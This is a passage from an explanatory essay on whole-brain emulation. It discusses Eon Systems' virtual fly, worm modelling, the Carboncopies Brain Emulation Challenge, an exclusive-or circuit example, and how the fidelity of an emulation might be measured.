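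The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from the same connectome. The trained models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the well-known cells that detect the direction of motion. Models with the same wiring but random parameters still predicted the light and dark preferences well but predicted direction poorly, which suggests that training on the circuit's function supplied some of the information missing from the connectome.

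That shortcut works best where researchers can state the task, as they can for motion vision. It is harder to see what task would recover one person's memories. Training also found various parameter settings that performed about equally well, and Koene wants recordings to remove that ambiguity. The network repeats an averaged local circuit across the eye, so it describes a typical fly rather than a particular one.

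### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that a connectome-based brain was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed the simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the mechanism. Events in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activate sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads a handful of output neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom", using mappings partly chosen by hand. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and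 the cycle repeats. The model's visual activity has little effect on what the fly does.

Eon has not said what the 91 per cent measures. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, made the same complaint in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The figure most likely comes from Shiu, who reported the same number and now works at Eon. If so, it measures how often the brain model's predictions about taste and grooming circuits agreed with experiments before the model had a body, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

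The model can't learn either. Andregg acknowledged that it has no plasticity rules and cannot form long-term memories. In Koene's terms, it has a transition function but no transition update function.

The harshest technical criticism came from Koene's own foundation, Carboncopies, whose *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argued that the trained body hides errors in the brain, so that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour. Independent scientists raised similar doubts. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the fly vision model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had made a fly body walk by training a network to link its legs to a simulated worm connectome.

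Brunton's experiment gives strong reason for caution about walking, but it doesn't show that the fly's wiring contributes nothing. Her group trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says it set its link partly by hand. The shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues also suggests that the actual wiring matters in deciding when to feed. Eon could repeat that test with the body attached to find out which behaviours in the video depend on the connectome.

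Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. In its technical post, Eon likewise warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough, and expects that a broader range of behaviour will need more functional data. The connectome Eon used lacks the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes a newer map that includes it.

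Koene's 2014 forecast for a fly emulation still looks reasonable. He guessed that it would take five to seven years before anyone could realistically propose such a project and another eight to ten to carry it out. He put the earliest date for a first draft at 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations, or 2029 to 2034. Eon's fly appeared at least three years before Koene's earliest date, but it is a weak candidate for an emulation because it does not learn and its leg movements are borrowed, and there is no agreed test for whether it counts. Koene's reasoning has held up less well than his dates, because he assumed that activity recording would advance as fast as connectomics had.

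### The worm

Researchers have had most of the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, but it has not been enough to emulate the worm, which has only 302 neurons. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues were still proposing to stimulate and record every neuron in the worm. They quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that nobody could go simply from the wiring to the dynamics of "even two neurons".

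The earlier OpenWorm project tried to simulate a worm from its published wiring, the properties of its muscles and the physics of swimming. Haspel and colleagues praise it as a start but conclude that it lacked the right data. Some later models reproduce particular behaviours, such as movement, without matching the whole nervous system.

The worm is hard to record even though it has few neurons. Schons points out that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, while its body bends into shapes that current tracking software can't follow. An animal with far more neurons can be easier to record if it tolerates being held still.

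Koene had doubts about the worm for other reasons. He told Muehlhauser that its neurons communicate without spikes, that nearly all of them are different, and that each performs a sophisticated function by itself. He compared them to 302 separate brain regions. A model of a mammal's brain may survive errors in a few neurons because many similar ones share a task, but one badly modelled cell in the worm could remove an entire function. He thought the fruit fly was a better small test because it sees and walks on limbs as mammals do, and he expected prostheses such as Berger's to do more to advance the field.

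These differences limit what success in the worm would prove about a human brain. They also make the worm weaker evidence for Koene's view, because its wiring may be an unusually poor guide to its activity. Shiu and colleagues cite chemical signalling outside the synapses as a cause. Their fly model did better, but on an easier test. The researchers mainly tested whether it predicted which neurons would respond and whether a muscle would move, and they warned that its exact firing rates were unlikely to be right.

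## Evidence from synthetic tissue, and how success would be measured

When a model of a brain makes a wrong prediction, researchers often can't tell why. They may have traced a branch to the wrong cell, made a synapse too strong, or left out a signal that matters. To find the error, they would need to compare the model with a brain whose connections, parameters and functions they already knew completely. According to Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, no such brain exists for humans, other primates, rats, mice or fruit flies, and one barely exists for *C. elegans*. This helps to explain why the Carboncopies Foundation still knew of no validated brain model in December 2025. The fly models had matched experiments on particular cells and behaviours, but nobody could score them against the whole fly brain.

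### From recording to functionalization

In 2012 Koene thought the main obstacle was a lack of functional recordings, so he put much hope in ticker tapes and wireless probes. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) instead calls the primary challenge functionalization, which means turning a wiring map into a running model by giving its parts working parameters. Later that year the Carboncopies Foundation likewise wrote that the bottleneck was no longer only collecting data, but also building and validating models from it.

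The foundation's account of the method has shifted too. On one undated page, Carboncopies describes system identification as depending on "a tremendous amount of recorded activity data" and, to a lesser extent, on the connectome. In its online roadmap, Carboncopies instead works mostly from connectomes, explaining that the most promising techniques that work in animals from invertebrates to humans mainly capture the structure of preserved tissue, sometimes with extra labels.

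This changes the order of work more than the principle, since Koene still wants both kinds of data. The foundation's test supplies simulated recordings alongside simulated microscope images. But a model built mostly from wiring must get its parameters from other sources, such as measurements of similar cells in other brains. That is close to Hayworth's approach, which Koene rejected in Moscow.

It is also doubtful that researchers now have enough data. Koene's 2025 abstract states that they can record from every neuron in certain species, including *C. elegans*, but the best worm recordings capture only about half of the animal's neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes models as "severely data-constrained" and notes that researchers rarely have structural and functional data from the same individual.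 Functionalization is therefore partly the old recording problem, because researchers struggle to set a model's parameters without the measurements that would determine them.

### Growing tissue with a known answer

Carboncopies wants to solve the validation problem by making the tissue in software, much as Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested with NETMORPH. That program, which Koene and his colleagues described in a 2009 paper, simulates how neurons grow axons and dendrites, the branches that send and receive signals. The foundation's Brain Emulation Challenge uses an extended version within BrainGenix, a larger simulation platform.

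The organisers begin with a function, such as recalling a whole pattern from a fragment. NETMORPH grows a population of neurons with many possible sites for synapses. BrainGenix selects some of these and adjusts the synapses' strengths, partly through learning rules based on spike timing, so that the circuit performs the function. Under the plan in Carboncopies (2024), the organisers then hide the circuit among other simulated tissue, such as glia and blood vessels. They now have the ground truth, meaning complete knowledge of the original system.

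Next, they simulate the experiments. The software produces electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, with adjustable noise and flaws. Participants must reconstruct a working circuit from these data alone. Under Carboncopies' *Standardized Format For Challenge Submissions*, they list the neurons and each connection's source, target, receptor type and strength. This format has no field for a firing threshold or a learning rule, so it could not express what Koene calls a transition update function. On its unfinished page *Submit A Solution*, Carboncopies also asks for parameter settings and allows other common model formats.

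The organisers plan to score behaviour first, by giving the reconstruction test inputs and comparing its output with the original's. They will also compare structure, partly through edit distance, the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one network into the other. They will compare dynamics by checking how closely the neurons' firing patterns correlate. Carboncopies' *BrainGenix-EVM* lists these measures as goals, with a warning that the software may not yet include them all.

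The early levels are much simpler than real tissue. In Carboncopies' *Challenge Level 1*, the space between neurons is empty, and each neuron consists of one cell body and one axon segment. The two types of neuron are easy to tell apart, and no connection has more than one synapse. *Challenge Level 2* adds branching axons and dendrites. Its images cover a block of 150 by 150 by 40 micrometres, less than a thousandth of the volume that MICrONS mapped.

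Even these levels could be hard. Participants couldn't estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses, as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly, because every connection has exactly one. They would have to infer strengths from the recordings, or from the size of the synapses if size in the simulated images indicates strength. The recordings may also be sparse. Level 1 places electrodes at least 250 micrometres apart, to match a real device. If Level 2 followed the same rule, only one vertical electrode would fit in its block, although it could record at several depths.

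The Challenge has not launched. In mid-2024 Carboncopies described it as "a few months shy of a proper launch" and hoped to fund prizes, but in March 2026 it still described the Challenge as in development. The Level 1 download is marked as unavailable and the Level 2 links are disabled, so there are no competition results.

Thomas Liao, who leads software development at Carboncopies, measured the software's speed in a thesis at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He found that a graphics processor generated large colour images about twice as fast as an ordinary processor. The speedup matters for making large data sets, but it doesn't show whether anyone can reconstruct a circuit from them.

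G-Node's *Introducing nuSPIC* describes a precedent for such a contest, a challenge based on simple networks of simulated spiking neurons. Its organisers wanted to test the common assumption that researchers can extract a network's function if they know its structure and activity completely, and noted that there was no clear evidence for it.

### A circuit for exclusive-or

Carboncopies also offers practice circuits whose ground truth is public. The simplest one in its *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* computes exclusive-or, producing an output spike when one of its two input neurons fires but not when both fire together. It has five principal neurons, which excite their targets, and two interneurons, which inhibit theirs, and it works only if the connection strengths are right.

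An invented circuit with the same number of cells shows why. Input neuron A excites neuron C, and input neuron B excites neuron D. Either C or D can make the output neuron, E, fire. A also excites an interneuron that inhibits D, while B excites another interneuron that inhibits C. Suppose every excitatory connection has a strength of 1.2, every inhibitory connection has a strength of 0.8, and a neuron fires when its total input reaches 1.

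If A fires alone, C receives 1.2 and fires, which makes E fire. The same happens through D if B fires alone. If A and B fire together, C and D each receive 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so both stay silent, and so does E.

Suppose a reconstruction has all eight connections and correctly labels each as excitatory or inhibitory, but sets the inhibitory strengths to 0.1. When A and B both fire, C and D each receive 1.1, so E fires when it should be silent. The circuit now computes "or" instead of exclusive-or, although its wiring is correct. It still gives the right output for the other three possible inputs, so if A and B rarely fire together, its activity will correlate almost perfectly with the original's.

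Spike recordings made with one input at a time would not reveal the error. When A fires alone, its interneuron inhibits D, which would have been silent anyway. To detect the error, researchers would have to stimulate A and B together or measure D's voltage below the firing threshold. This supports Koene's case for functional data and the later point that passive recording may not be enough.

Correct behaviour doesn't prove that the strengths are correct either. Any inhibitory strength above 0.2 makes this circuit compute exclusive-or, so a reconstruction with 0.3 would pass a test of behaviour. But if learning later raised the excitatory strengths to 1.6, the original would still work, because C and D would receive 0.8 when both inputs fired. In the reconstruction, they would receive 1.3 and fire. A test of present behaviour can therefore miss an error that appears only after the circuit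 changes.

The example also ignores timing. Inhibition has to cross two synapses to reach C or D, while excitation crosses only one. If the inhibition arrives too late, the circuit fails even if the synapses have the right strengths.

### How far success would carry over

The designers of the Challenge must choose how their circuits represent information, but nobody fully knows how real brains do it. Carboncopies considers it almost certain that some of its assumptions about this neural code are wrong or incomplete, and suggests treating the synthetic tissue as if it came from a newly discovered species related to known ones. A good method should work on tissue with an unfamiliar code, because researchers can't assume they know the code in biological tissue either.

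This is a reasonable defence of the Challenge as a test of methods. If a method can't recover a small circuit from clean data, researchers have good reason to distrust its results on a real brain. Success on synthetic tissue is weaker evidence, because a method might exploit regularities that the software creates and biology lacks. The foundation acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee success on biological data.

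Carboncopies compares the Challenge to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images that helped researchers improve computer vision. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet consists mostly of real photographs, which people could label correctly by looking at them. Nobody can label the function of a piece of brain that way, so the foundation has to generate its data.

Synthetic tissue also can't settle the dispute between Koene and Hayworth, because its designers choose how structure relates to function. If they make larger synapses stronger, a method that infers strength from size will succeed on that tissue, no matter how reliable the relationship is in a human brain.

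### Kording's objection

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording doubts that better methods of inference will be enough. At the foundation's workshop in February 2025, he argued that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale, and may require measuring molecules. In an earlier talk, *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, he called estimating neurons' influence on one another from observed activity a generally "ill-posed" problem, meaning that the data don't determine a single reliable answer.

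If each of the eight connections in the exclusive-or circuit could have one of ten strengths, there would be 100 million combinations. Someone who recorded only the inputs and the output might have to search them all. With recordings from all seven neurons, a researcher could fit each receiving neuron separately and try only 320 combinations, which is the benefit of Koene's dense reference points. But even MICrONS, with its hundreds of millions of synapses, lacks such recordings for inhibitory neurons.

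Measuring molecules could avoid some of this inference. In principle, researchers might estimate the strength of an inhibitory synapse from its receptors and other proteins, without having to record both inputs firing together. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, note that imaging can now capture the molecular composition of synapses as well as their locations, and that its cost is falling exponentially. They also concede that researchers have so far learned little from such detailed structural data about the parameters of individual neurons and synapses.

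Researchers would first have to learn how molecules determine those parameters, using tissue in which they had measured both. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Kording and the neuroengineer Edward Boyden propose starting with *C. elegans*, observing and controlling its whole nervous system and mapping its molecules and wiring. If this worked and the rules carried over to larger brains, an emulation might not need functional recordings from the particular brain it copied. Hayworth would then be right that a preserved brain could be enough, though wiring alone would still be insufficient, as Koene argues.

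### What counts as a faithful emulation

Even with complete data, researchers would need to agree on what to compare. In its criticism of Eon's virtual fly, Carboncopies argued that an emulation should be judged by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as the original's, rather than by whether it completes a task. It acknowledged that there was no consensus on a full list of criteria, but thought the list would almost certainly have to include internal states. For a fly, researchers could check whether the model's internal compass behaves like a living fly's and whether the model has a particular fly's memories.

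This fits poorly with the Challenge, which gives behaviour the greatest weight and treats the accuracy of individual neurons as secondary. The two are easier to reconcile for a small circuit, whose outputs would be internal signals in a larger brain. But the exclusive-or example shows that a model of even a small circuit can match its outputs with the wrong parameters.

Linssen and Koene use "fidelity" for how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the original person. Higher fidelity usually requires more resources. For example, processing the brain images for longer could recover more synapses, but with diminishing returns. If synapses store memories, any synapses the software misses could leave the emulated person with amnesia. Modellers can also save memory and power by storing each synaptic strength with 8 bits instead of 64, or by dividing each neuron into fewer compartments,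 but nobody knows in advance which saving would do the least harm.

An approximation that seems harmless by itself may also matter in combination with many others. Linssen and Koene compare this to genetic studies of intelligence, which have found hundreds of relevant places in the genome, each with a tiny effect.

They propose testing at two levels. For the network, researchers would compare how often neurons fire, how much the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly neurons' activity is correlated, and how the network responds to stimulation. For the person, they would use established psychological tests. In an N-back test, someone watches a sequence of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In a Stroop test, someone sees the name of one colour printed in another and names the ink colour. Other tests would cover language, movement, planning, social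 understanding, specific personal memories and professional skills.

The aim is to match the original person's profile, so an emulation fails if it scores much higher or much lower than the person did. Researchers would also need to know how much the person's scores vary from day to day. If someone remembers six items on Monday and seven on Tuesday, an emulation's score of seven is little evidence of an error.

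Linssen and Koene suggest checking whether each test gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers could also vary the emulation's time step or numerical precision to see which changes affect the results. Neither level has a standard set of tests. Some tests overlap, important abilities may have no test, and nobody has established how close a score must be. Spike measurements are especially hard to interpret because researchers generally can't tell what neural activity means.

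Combining the results into one number would require deciding how much each ability matters. Suppose one emulation preserves 95 per cent of a person's tested memories but only 60 per cent of their motor skills, while another has the reverse scores. Their averages are the same, but a historian might prefer the first and a pianist the second. Linssen and Koene expect people and organisations to make different trade-offs. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

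Uploading could itself change someone's personality and goals, which would make later differences hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest testing the emulation soon after it starts running, before new experiences change it much.
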